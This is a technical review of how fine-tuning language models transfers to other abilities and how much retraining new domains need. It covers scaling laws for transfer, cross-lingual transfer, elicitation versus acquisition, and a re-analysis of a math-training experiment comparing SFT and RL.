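# Fine-tuning and transfer: how far a retrained model's abilities reach, and how much retraining a new domain takes

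## Fine-tuning, transfer and how both are measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a smaller or narrower set of data than it was first trained on. A company with a general-purpose language model may fine-tune it on medical notes, a programming language or solved mathematics problems instead of paying to build a specialist model from scratch. It is hard to predict whether training on one subject will change the model's ability in others, and how much training a new subject will take.

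Training a model on one subject often seems to change its performance on others, and whether it improves or worsens depends on how close the subjects are and on the training method. Performance tends to improve on related subjects, but on distant ones it may improve a little, stay the same or get much worse. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained an open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. One version learned by trial and reward, and another learned to copy worked solutions. Both became far better at mathematics. On a separate test of following instructions, the original model scored 69.2%, the version trained by trial and reward scored 70.0%, and the version trained to copy solutions scored 42.3%.

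How much retraining a new domain takes depends mostly on what the model has already learned. A handful of examples may be enough to bring out an ability that the model has but rarely shows. If the model lacks the knowledge, teaching it can take billions of words of training text.

### What training changes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. The model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. In training, a program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual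 next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. Each adjustment of the weights, normally computed over a batch of texts, is called an optimisation step.

Pretraining is the first and largest run of this kind. It uses a broad collection of web pages, books and code, and gives a model most of its knowledge. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning starts from a parent model and changes its weights to produce a derived model. Writing better instructions into a question doesn't change the weights, so it isn't fine-tuning, even if the answers improve.

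Developers adapt a parent in three main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect questions with example answers, written by people or by another model, and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, a reward scores each one, for example on whether its final answer is correct, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. RL is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on text it wrote itself. The two versions in the mathematics experiment differed in this respect, and the one that followed instructions poorly had learned from solutions that a larger model wrote.

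The third way, continued pretraining, trains the model on more raw text without questions or answers, usually billions of tokens from one domain. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give the examples of Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which began as general models and became specialists through training on large amounts of code and mathematics.

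Developers also choose how many of the weights to train. Thinking Machines says it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what can be learned from a gigabit or a megabit of training data. The most common way to train fewer weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a matrix (table) of weights W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + sBA, where the constant s sets how strongly the add-on counts. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide (their "rank"), LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead, less than 1% as many. A lower rank limits how much the add-on can store. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), which applies LoRA to continued pretraining, treats the rank and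 the scaling constant as the settings that govern how much of a model's capacity goes to new information.

### Near and far transfer

Transfer is a change in performance in one domain caused by training in another. The term comes from the psychology of learning. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that they share elements. The distinction between near and far transfer also comes from psychology. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes near transfer as transfer from one school task to a very similar one, and far transfer as transfer from school subjects to settings outside school.

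For a language model, mathematics is close to physics, because both need equations and long chains of deduction, but far from conversation. Huan and colleagues sort their tests roughly by this distance into mathematics, other reasoning tasks (such as science questions, coding and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning (such as answering questions in a dialogue or following formatting instructions).

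A new task may share facts, a method or only a style of answer with the old one, so transfer could be near in one respect and far in another. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of psychology experiments on people, separates nine dimensions of transfer and calls it misguided to estimate one effect size for far transfer as a whole. There is no obvious reason why a single number would work better for models.

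Transfer is positive if the other domain improves, negative if it gets worse, and absent if nothing changes. Huan and colleagues measure it with an index, which divides the average relative gain on tests outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies the result by 100. If fine-tuning lifts a model from 50 to 75 in mathematics (a gain of 50%) and lowers it from 40 to 36 in conversation (a loss of 10%), the index for conversation is −20. The sign shows the direction of transfer, but the size needs care because each gain is relative to the parent's own score. A rise from 10 to 70 counts as 600% and a rise from 60 to 70 as 17%, so a single test on which the parent scored very low can dominate the average.

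Forgetting is a drop in performance from the parent model's level after fine-tuning. It can appear on any off-topic question, meaning one outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and it can be crude. For example, the nutrition model in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) answers "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value.

### Elicitation and acquisition

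A parent model that scores near zero on a chemistry test may lack knowledge of chemistry, or it may have plenty and fail for a trivial reason. For example, models fresh from pretraining continue text, and some respond to a question by writing more questions, so a program that marks only bare answers may find nothing to mark. Suppose one model fails in this way and another fails from ignorance, and a developer fine-tunes both until each scores 60%. The test records the same gain for both, but the training got the first model to use an ability it already had (elicitation) and gave the second knowledge it lacked (acquisition). *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), which calls acquisition "teaching", points out that both cases can start from the same score because a test measures only the ability a model demonstrates.

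The two cases need very different amounts of retraining, and Donoway and colleagues use deliberately simple models to explain why. "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct continuations, including "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem". A model that can already add only has to learn which kind of answer is expected, and one example may be enough. If the model starts with *m* equally likely interpretations of a task and one example rules out all but one, that example removes log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty, or 10 bits for 1,024 interpretations.

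Acquisition seems more like collecting a full set of picture cards from random packets. If a subject consists of *n* separate pieces of knowledge and each example shows one at random, seeing every piece at least once takes on the order of *n* log *n* examples, or about 7,500 for 1,000 pieces. In real subjects, facts are related and a model can infer some from others. Donoway and colleagues offer these simplified cases as illustrations rather than descriptions of real networks. But it is plausible that acquisition takes more training than elicitation, and *Bits That Count*, which measures how much usable information training adds to a model, finds a gap of orders of magnitude between the two for comparable performance.

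An intermediate case is a parent model that has the ability but rarely shows it. If a parent solves a certain problem once in 200 attempts on average, a test that allows one attempt will nearly always record a failure, while 200 attempts have about a 63% chance of including at least one success. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore base their definition on what the parent can produce within a practical budget of attempts. They count training as creation (acquisition, in the terms used here) only if it enlarges that set of outputs. Whether the parent could *ever* have produced the answer is not a useful test, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability.

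Their analysis also shows how large a gain elicitation alone can produce. RL usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the parent model. Under the ideal solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and β is 0.1, the odds of a right answer go up by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A success rate of 1 in 200 then becomes about 99%, even though the parent could already give the same answers.

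Li and Liu reject the common view that SFT merely imitates while RL discovers. SFT on answers from a stronger model can teach the parent something it would not have reached by itself, and RL under a strong penalty may only amplify what the parent could already do. Neither the name of the method nor the final score shows whether training added an ability or drew out an existing one. Researchers can get evidence, though not proof, by sampling the parent many times, seeing how few examples produce the gain, or restricting the training itself. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* lets only a small, random selection of weights change, on the reasoning that a very small change can unlock an ability but has little room to store one.

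Losses are open to the same doubt. Harmon and colleagues warn that a lower score may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that is still in the weights. If so, a little more training, or even a better prompt, might restore the score.

### Units of retraining

Studies measure retraining in examples, tokens, optimisation steps or computation, and they do not always give the information needed to convert between these units. For example, three passes over 10,000 solved problems of 1,000 tokens each make 30 million tokens. If the developer updates the weights after every 32 problems, the run has about 940 steps. Training compute is usually estimated at six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight per token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for this run on a model with 8 billion weights. If the model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the run used two millionths of the pretraining compute. Continued pretraining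 of the same model on 100 billion tokens would use about 0.7%.

Counting examples makes sense when experts have to write them, because the experts are then the main expense. But one example may be a one-word label and another a proof of 20,000 tokens. In RL the count is even more ambiguous, because 1,000 problems with 16 attempts at each make 16,000 texts, all of which the model must first generate. Tokens are a better unit for raw text, though some studies count characters. The number of training steps means little unless one also knows the batch size and how far each step moves the weights.

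Fine-tuning compute as a share of the parent model's training compute is the easiest figure to compare across models of different sizes. It leaves out the cost of producing the data, which can be the larger expense if the examples came from a stronger model or from months of specialist work. LoRA reduces this share much less than it reduces the number of trained weights, because every token still has to pass through the whole network.

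### Two comparisons

Any claim about what fine-tuning gained or lost needs a baseline, usually the parent model. Researchers give both models the same test and subtract one score from the other. Most evidence about transfer and forgetting has this form, but average scores can hide changes on individual questions. A model that scores 70% before and after fine-tuning may have kept all its correct answers, or it may have lost a tenth of them and gained as many on other questions.

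Harmon and colleagues therefore compare answers question by question. Each question falls into one of four cases: right both times (retention), right and then wrong (forgetting), wrong and then right (backward transfer), or wrong both times (non-acquisition). Lucky guesses distort these counts. On questions with four options, a model that guesses blindly both times will be right and then wrong on about 3 questions in 16, so 19% of the questions will be counted as forgotten even though it never knew the answers. They use the scores and the number of options to estimate the changes that guessing alone would produce, then subtract them. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, which is a simplification, but a less serious one than leaving the counts uncorrected.

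The other baseline is a model of the same size that starts from random weights and trains only on the new subject. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) use it in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* to express the value of pretraining as an amount of data. If a fine-tuned model reaches a certain loss with 1 million characters of computer code, and a model trained from scratch needs 50 million to reach the same loss, then pretraining was worth the other 49 million characters. They call this amount the "effective data transferred".

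This second comparison is expensive because it requires training fresh models, and it measures how well a model predicts text, not whether its answers are correct. The two comparisons can also give different results, because a derived model can be much better than its parent at a subject and still be worse than a fresh model, if there is enough data on the subject to make training from scratch worthwhile.

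## Scaling experiments: how much data pretraining saves in a new domain

Comparing a fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch measures how much pretraining helps for one model and one dataset. Scaling experiments repeat the comparison across many model and dataset sizes, then fit a formula, called a scaling law, that can estimate the benefit in untested cases. The estimates vary a lot by domain, but pretraining generally helps most when new data is scarce, and with enough new data it can hurt performance.

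### Effective data transferred

Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI measured transfer from English to the programming language Python. The two are fairly distant, although Python programs contain some English in their comments and function names. Some of their models trained only on Python. Others trained first on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, or on a mix of half text and half code in other programming languages, and then on Python. The largest models were about 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and the amount of Python data varied about as widely. Each model trained until its loss on unseen Python stopped improving.

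When Python was scarce, the effective data transferred (the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to catch up) followed a simple formula:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the constants k, α and β to their results. For models pretrained on English text, k is 1.9 × 10⁴, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

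For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38, which is about 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 140 million characters. Pretraining is therefore worth about 475 times the Python supplied. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 off their graph for the same case. Because the formula covers four orders of magnitude in model size, it will miss some points by a factor of two, so its results are best treated as rough.

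With 100 times as much Python (30 million characters), D_T rises only by a factor of 2.3 (100^0.18), to about 330 million characters. Pretraining is then equivalent to about 11 times the data supplied. This saving is larger in absolute terms, but it matters much less to someone who already has 30 million characters.

The formula holds only up to a limit, which Hernandez and colleagues set at 10% of the data a model of a given size would need to reach 99% of the performance it would have with unlimited Python. Their estimate of that amount is noisy. But they treat 300 million characters as scarce data when they compare the compute needed for fine-tuning and for training from scratch, so both examples, 300,000 and 30 million characters, should be within the limit for a model of this size.

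The exponents also imply that making the model ten times as large increases transfer about as much as using 100 times as much Python, since either change multiplies D_T by about 2.3 or 2.4. With a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch soon stop improving as they get larger, while pretrained ones keep improving.

Pretraining on data closer to the target helps more. For the mix of text and other code, β stays at 0.38, but k rises to 2.1 × 10⁵ and α falls to 0.096. For the first example, the formula then gives about 1,800 times the data supplied, and for the second, 28 times. Hernandez and colleagues were surprised that the improvement wasn't larger, because they had guessed that, with very little Python, adding the code would multiply the effective data by more than ten.

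Ordinary web text contains some Python, so part of the apparent transfer could come from Python the models saw in pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the pretraining text. If the Python already in that text explained this, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective data. But the effective data rose by a factor of 4.5, which suggests that the text originally contained much less than 0.3% Python and that most of the effect was real transfer.

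The experiments cover only one target domain, and they measure loss rather than whether a model's programs work. The models were also trained on raw text, so the formula may not apply to supervised fine-tuning or RL. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated the formula to a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. They estimated that, without any fine-tuning, pretraining such a model on text was equivalent to training it on 370 million characters of Python. They call this estimate speculative because the model is about 100 times larger than those they trained.

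### Ossification

Pretraining can also hurt. Among models with a million weights trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, those trained only on Python reached a lower loss than the pretrained ones. The small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the Python that should have brought them close to their best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, the idea being that pretraining can leave the weights unable to adapt well.

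It is unclear how much of this comes from pretraining itself. Hernandez and colleagues took their learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, from earlier models trained from scratch on ordinary text, and they tried only a few alternatives. They acknowledge that better tuning might fix the problem and that large models might behave differently. Even without ossification, the saving in computation seems to disappear as data increases. With 300 million characters of Python, fine-tuning reached a given loss with less computation than training from scratch, not counting the computation used for pretraining. With about 30 times more data, the best results from the two methods were similar for a given amount of computation.

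### Transfer between languages

A similar reversal appears in larger models when the new domain is a human language. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models with 2 billion weights on each of eight languages. Some started from random weights and others from a checkpoint (a saved copy) of a model already trained on many languages. The fine-tuned models were better at first, but the ones trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

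Longpre and colleagues have no explanation for the differences between languages, and they warn that a checkpoint trained for longer or on another mix of languages would move the crossover. Still, 144 billion tokens is a lot of text. In their experiments, Hindi and Swahili didn't have enough text, so the models trained on the same material many times, with diminishing returns. For a language with little text, fine-tuning is probably the better choice at any realistic budget.

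Longpre and colleagues also measured how much training on one language helps with another. For each target language, they recorded the loss a model reached after training on 42 billion tokens of that language alone. They then counted how many tokens a model trained on an equal mix of the target and one other language needed to reach the same loss. If it needs 84 billion, it has trained on the same 42 billion tokens of the target language, so the other language has neither helped nor hurt and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if it needs 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion. They measured 80 language pairs this way and estimated scores for the remaining pairs among 38 languages from other training results.

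Pairs that share a script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. A shared script therefore reduced interference on average but didn't remove it. Some closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, did help each other. English was the most widely useful source, ranking among the five best for 19 of the 30 target languages in the main table.

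Transfer in one direction barely predicted transfer in the other, with a correlation of −0.11 across all language pairs. French and Spanish had similar effects on each other, but Chinese and Farsi did not. These languages were trained together in one run, so the scores are better evidence about mixing languages in pretraining than about fine-tuning on a new one.

The scaling law in *ATLAS* keeps the idea of effective data but divides it by source. In simplified form:

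D_eff = D_t + Σ τᵢDᵢ + τ_other × D_other

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language. Each Dᵢ is the number in one of the three languages that most often appear alongside it in training, and D_other is the number in all the remaining data. Each τ is the number of target-language tokens that one token from the corresponding source is worth. The full version also discounts text that the model has already been trained on. Giving those three languages their own τ values improved the law's predictions for mixtures that Longpre and colleagues had left out when fitting it, raising R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) from 0.66 to 0.82.

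Training a model on many languages together reduces the data needed for each one but requires a larger model. Longpre and colleagues estimate that to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then gets about 32% less text than before, and in the larger model, transfer between languages makes up for the difference.

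### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues did not vary the amount of pretraining, so their formula can't show how much more of it would help. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 checkpoints from different stages in the pretraining of one model, a member of the open Pythia family with 2.8 billion weights. He fine-tuned them on small samples from five datasets, in 750 runs altogether, and fitted a law that other researchers had proposed for images:

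L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the loss on the new data, p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each dataset, and α and β don't mean the same thing as in the Python formula. E is the loss that no training can remove, because no text is entirely predictable. As pretraining continues, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero and leaves G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. Even after unlimited pretraining, the loss would still be G × f^−β above E, and only more fine-tuning data could reduce that excess.

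| New data | Transfer gap G | Fine-tuning exponent β | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 |

The encyclopedia is a set of biographies from an imaginary universe, written by a language model for the experiment. Its gap is the largest, as expected, because text about the real world doesn't contain these invented facts. By the end of pretraining, after 143,000 steps, A × p^−α has fallen to about 0.05, while the gap is 2.57. Unlimited further pretraining would therefore cut the avoidable loss by only about 2%, while ten times as much fine-tuning data would cut it by about 25%. For the mathematics papers, unlimited pretraining would cut it by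 about 20%, and ten times the data by about 13%. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on collecting fine-tuning examples when the gap is large.

Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome, because DNA looks nothing like the text on which the model trained, but the gap was small. He suggests that the sequence had little structure the model could learn. In the extreme case of random digits, a model could learn only that they are random, which would take very few examples. The high irreducible loss for the genome fits this explanation.

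The Enron emails were part of the model's pretraining data, yet their gap is larger than the genome's. G therefore depends on how much there is to learn in a domain as well as how unfamiliar the domain is. The different values of β also make it risky to compare one dataset's gap with another's. Barnett's samples were tiny, at 10 to 1,100 tokens. He thinks larger models may have smaller gaps, which seems plausible given the Python results, but he tested only one size of model and so can't confirm it.

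### From text to images and proteins

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues tested whether training on language helps with data that isn't language. They froze the main layers of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, using the version with about 124 million weights. They trained only about 0.1% of the weights, in the parts that take in the data, mark positions, rescale signals between layers and produce an answer. The tasks included copying and comparing strings of bits, working out nested list operations, classifying small images, and assigning proteins to one of 1,195 types of fold.

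The frozen model did about as well as transformers (networks of the same type as GPT-2) trained in full on each task. It scored 38.4% against 38% on the list operations, and 12.7% against 9% on the proteins. Lu and colleagues concluded that a language model's layers may perform computations useful for almost any sequence.

On the lists and the proteins, at least half of the benefit of pretraining over ordinary random weights seems to come from the general scale of the weights, which has little to do with language. In control experiments by Lu and colleagues, a frozen network with random weights scored 34.3% on the lists and 9.3% on the proteins. When they drew new random weights with the same average and spread as GPT-2's in each layer, the scores rose to 37.4% and 11.0%. The same change made the scores worse on colour images, so scale doesn't explain everything.

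The comparison with full training turned out to depend on the learning rate. Lu and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 for nearly all tasks, which is just below the point where training all the weights breaks down. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and kept the best for each version of the model. Their test accuracies, in per cent, were:

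| Version of the model | List operations | Handwritten digits | Colour images | Images read pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained on text | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully fine-tuned after pretraining on text | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Freezing the main layers now looks like a poor choice, and it led to much lower scores on three of the tasks. The scores on the list task can't be compared with the earlier ones, because Rothermel and colleagues also fixed an error that had cut off long questions and dropped their closing brackets. When all the weights could change, pretraining on text still added almost six points on images read one pixel at a time and a fraction of a point on handwritten digits. It made no clear difference on the other two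 tasks.

Pretraining could also shorten training. On the pixel task, the fully fine-tuned model took 53,000 steps to match the frozen pretrained model's best score, while the same network starting from random weights took 180,000. But on the list operations, the pretrained model needed almost twice as many steps as the randomly initialized one. Transfer from text to other data is therefore possible but uneven, and Rothermel and colleagues leave open which features of a task determine whether it occurs. Their result is also a reason for caution about ossification, because Hernandez and colleagues searched only briefly for better learning rates.

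### Transfer in cosmology

Pretraining is particularly attractive when new examples are hard to produce. In cosmology, an example may be a simulated universe. Researchers run simulations with known properties, train a network to infer those properties from how matter clumps together, and hope to apply it to real surveys. Simulations that add neutrinos with mass or change the law of gravity often take far more computing time than simulations of the standard model of cosmology.

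In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) pretrained small networks on up to 22,000 simulations of the standard cosmological model. They then fine-tuned the networks on simulations of changes to that model, which take more computing. They had about 1,000 to 2,000 of these for each change. The input was the power spectrum, 79 numbers that describe how strongly matter clumps at different scales. For neutrinos with mass, the pretrained network needed almost ten times fewer of the compute-heavy simulations than a network trained from scratch to reach the same average error. The gains were similar for modified gravity. Pretraining helped even with only 2,000 standard simulations.

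Krishnaraj and colleagues also tried the marked power spectrum, a variant that is much more sensitive to the mass of neutrinos. With this input, pretraining lowered the average error across all properties but made the network worse at estimating neutrino mass and σ8, a measure of how clumpy matter is.

The reason seems to be that neutrino mass and σ8 affect the data in similar ways. Massive neutrinos reduce clumping at small scales, and so does a lower σ8. Neutrinos have no mass in the standard simulations, so the network learns to attribute small-scale differences to σ8 and the total amount of matter. It then has to unlearn part of this during fine-tuning. Krishnaraj and colleagues examined which inputs drove the estimates before and after fine-tuning. They found that the σ8 estimate's dependence on small scales had changed sign, and that the neutrino mass estimate now depended on small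 scales the way the σ8 estimate had before.

The harm here was greatest when the expensive simulations were few, which is when pretraining should help most. Ossification, by contrast, harms small models when new data is plentiful. So even when data in a new domain is scarce, pretraining may not help with every part of it, especially if the model has learned a rule that the new domain breaks.

The network's design also affected the results. Krishnaraj and colleagues got the best results by including spare outputs during pretraining and later assigning them to the new properties. The worst design kept the pretrained weights frozen and added a new network trained on top of them. With fewer than 100 of the compute-intensive simulations, this design did about as well as the others, but with more it did worse than even a network that had not been pretrained on the standard simulations.

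## Single-subject training experiments: how the training method affects other abilities

Training the same parent model on the same subject can produce very different models, depending on the training method. In the experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base by Huan and colleagues, SFT on another model's mathematics solutions badly damaged some unrelated abilities, while RL on the same problems mostly left them intact or improved them. The cause is still in dispute. The SFT models may have been damaged because they learned from text they hadn't written themselves, or because their training steps were too large. Some of the measured damage may also come from the way the tests mark long answers.

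### The audit of released models

Huan and colleagues began by testing more than 20 released models that were good at mathematics. They used twelve tests in three groups:

- **Mathematics:** MATH-500, OlympiadBench, and the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American competition with 30 questions in each paper.
- **Other reasoning:** graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and healthcare exams (HeadQA).
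- **Non-reasoning:** questions in a dialogue about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following checkable instructions (IFEval) and telling facts from fabrications (HaluEval).

They summarised the results with their Transferability Index, which is the average relative gain in a group of tests as a percentage of the average relative gain in mathematics.

The preprint lists this index for nine models trained with SFT and six trained with RL. On the non-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models have a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3, and five of the six RL models have a positive one. On other reasoning tasks, the two groups' results overlap much more. Eight of the nine SFT models have a positive index, and two of the RL models have a lower index than six of the SFT models.

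The audit's two groups started from different kinds of parent model, so their results aren't directly comparable. Seven of the nine SFT models started from parents already trained to follow instructions, while all six RL models started from parents that had only been pretrained. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from its parent's 80.0% on IFEval to 47.7%. SimpleRL-7B, an RL model, rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. The two finished at almost the same level, but the SFT model's parent had scored 32.6 points higher, so the SFT model could lose much more.

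The index can also hide large differences. On IFEval, the RL model DAPO-Qwen-32B dropped from 83.8% to 59.8%, while the SFT model LIMO-32B dropped only from 79.1% to 75.9%. Yet their non-reasoning indices are almost the same, at −6.8 and −6.7. The index divides by the relative gain in mathematics, and DAPO's gain was more than three times LIMO's, which offset its larger losses on most of the non-reasoning tests.

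The highest non-reasoning index, 104.5, belongs to Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, whose IFEval score fell from 30.7% to 28.9%. Most of its index comes from CoQA, where its score rose from 0.3% to 1.3%, a relative gain of 333%. The entry for the RL version of General-Reasoner also seems to contain an error, because its index is printed as 38.9 but its published scores give about −6.5. The audit is therefore a reason to suspect that the training method matters, but it can't show how much.

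### One parent trained in three ways

In the controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing models with different base models by training all three from Qwen3-14B-Base. They collected 47,000 mathematics problems for the training. For the two SFT models, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. One set of solutions came from Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the other from its "non-thinking" mode.

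The RL model trained without solutions from the teacher. It made 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for correct final answers, with no penalty for drifting from the parent. According to *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, an online course on training with feedback, developers of reasoning models often dropped this penalty to help the models learn.

SFT took about 138 steps of 512 problems, or one and a half passes over the data, and RL took 140 steps of the same size. But RL used far more computation because the model generated about 1.15 million attempts during training.

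The scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Parent | SFT on thinking solutions | SFT on non-thinking solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
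| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL and SFT on thinking solutions gave similar results on three of the four mathematics tests, but their effects on other abilities differed much more. RL improved programming by 10.9 points, while SFT on thinking solutions made it 7.8 points worse. On the non-reasoning tests, RL raised the average from 45.7% to 53.2%, but SFT lowered it to 21.1% with thinking solutions and 29.0% with non-thinking solutions.

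The RL-trained model scored higher than its parent on all twelve tests, which a flaw in any single test is unlikely to explain. However, the preprint reports only one run of each kind, and some of the gains are small. The rise from 69.2% to 70.0% in instruction following, for example, is better evidence that RL did no harm than that it helped.

### How one test drives the index

The Transferability Index values for the same results are confusing. On other reasoning tasks, the preprint reports 79.6 for RL, 68.6 for SFT on thinking solutions and 741.5 for SFT on non-thinking solutions. If the last figure is taken at face value, SFT on non-thinking solutions would be by far the best way to improve other kinds of reasoning.

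The RL model's relative gains were 35% on GPQA-Diamond, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 511% on ACPBench and 7% on HeadQA, an average of 148%. Its average gain in mathematics was 176%, so the index should be 83.9 instead of the printed 79.6. For SFT on thinking solutions, the same calculation gives 85.7 instead of 68.6, slightly ahead of RL.

ACPBench dominates these figures because the parent scored only 10.7% on it, which is worse than blind guessing on a multiple-choice test with nine options per question. The parent could probably answer more questions than its score suggests, but often failed to answer in a form that the marking program could read. All three kinds of training raised the score to between 65% and 70%, which looks more like elicitation of existing ability than transfer of mathematical skill.

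Removing this one test changes the result:

| Version | Index as printed | Index recomputed | Index without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on thinking solutions | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT on non-thinking solutions | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |
| RL | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |

Without ACPBench, only RL has a positive index. The very large figure for SFT on non-thinking solutions came from dividing the ACPBench gain by an average gain in mathematics of only 18%. The average score on the other three tests was 36.6% for the parent, 46.2% after RL, 37.5% after SFT on thinking solutions and 35.7% after SFT on non-thinking solutions. So RL improved other kinds of reasoning by about ten points. SFT made little difference on average because its gains in science offset its losses in programming and healthcare.

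The non-reasoning index has a similar weakness. The RL model's published value is 29.3, but it drops to 4.6 without CoQA, where the model's score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. For the SFT models, the index stays strongly negative (−37.4 and −246.7). The evidence that SFT harmed non-reasoning abilities is therefore more robust than the evidence that RL improved them.

The preprint also gives the wrong average for RL on other reasoning tasks. It lists 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0. The same table lists RL's average lead over the better SFT score on each test as 5.1 points, which is consistent with 51.0.

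### Lost ability or a change of style

A score of 2.3% on HaluEval is suspiciously low. The test measures whether a model can tell factual content from fabrications, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT models probably weren't answering in the expected format.

Results from another model in the preprint support this explanation. Qwen3-14B, the version that its developer trained for general use, can answer with or without thinking, depending on a marker in the prompt. With thinking switched on, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 27.3% to 79.0%, but its score fell from 90.5% to 42.9% on IFEval, from 70.7% to 5.5% on HaluEval and from 44.1% to 2.6% on CoQA. The weights were the same in both modes, so forgetting can't explain the lower scores. In thinking mode, its scores on the last three tests were close to those of the SFT model trained on thinking solutions (42.3%, 2.3% and 1.7%).

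In one example, Huan and colleagues asked the models for a resignation email and told them to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else. The RL model did so and then wrote the email. The SFT model began with "Okay, so I need to write an email" and kept discussing the instructions, repeating itself for more than 3,000 tokens, and never completed the task. In its reasoning, it mentioned the correct title and a suitable tone, so it still had much of the relevant ability.

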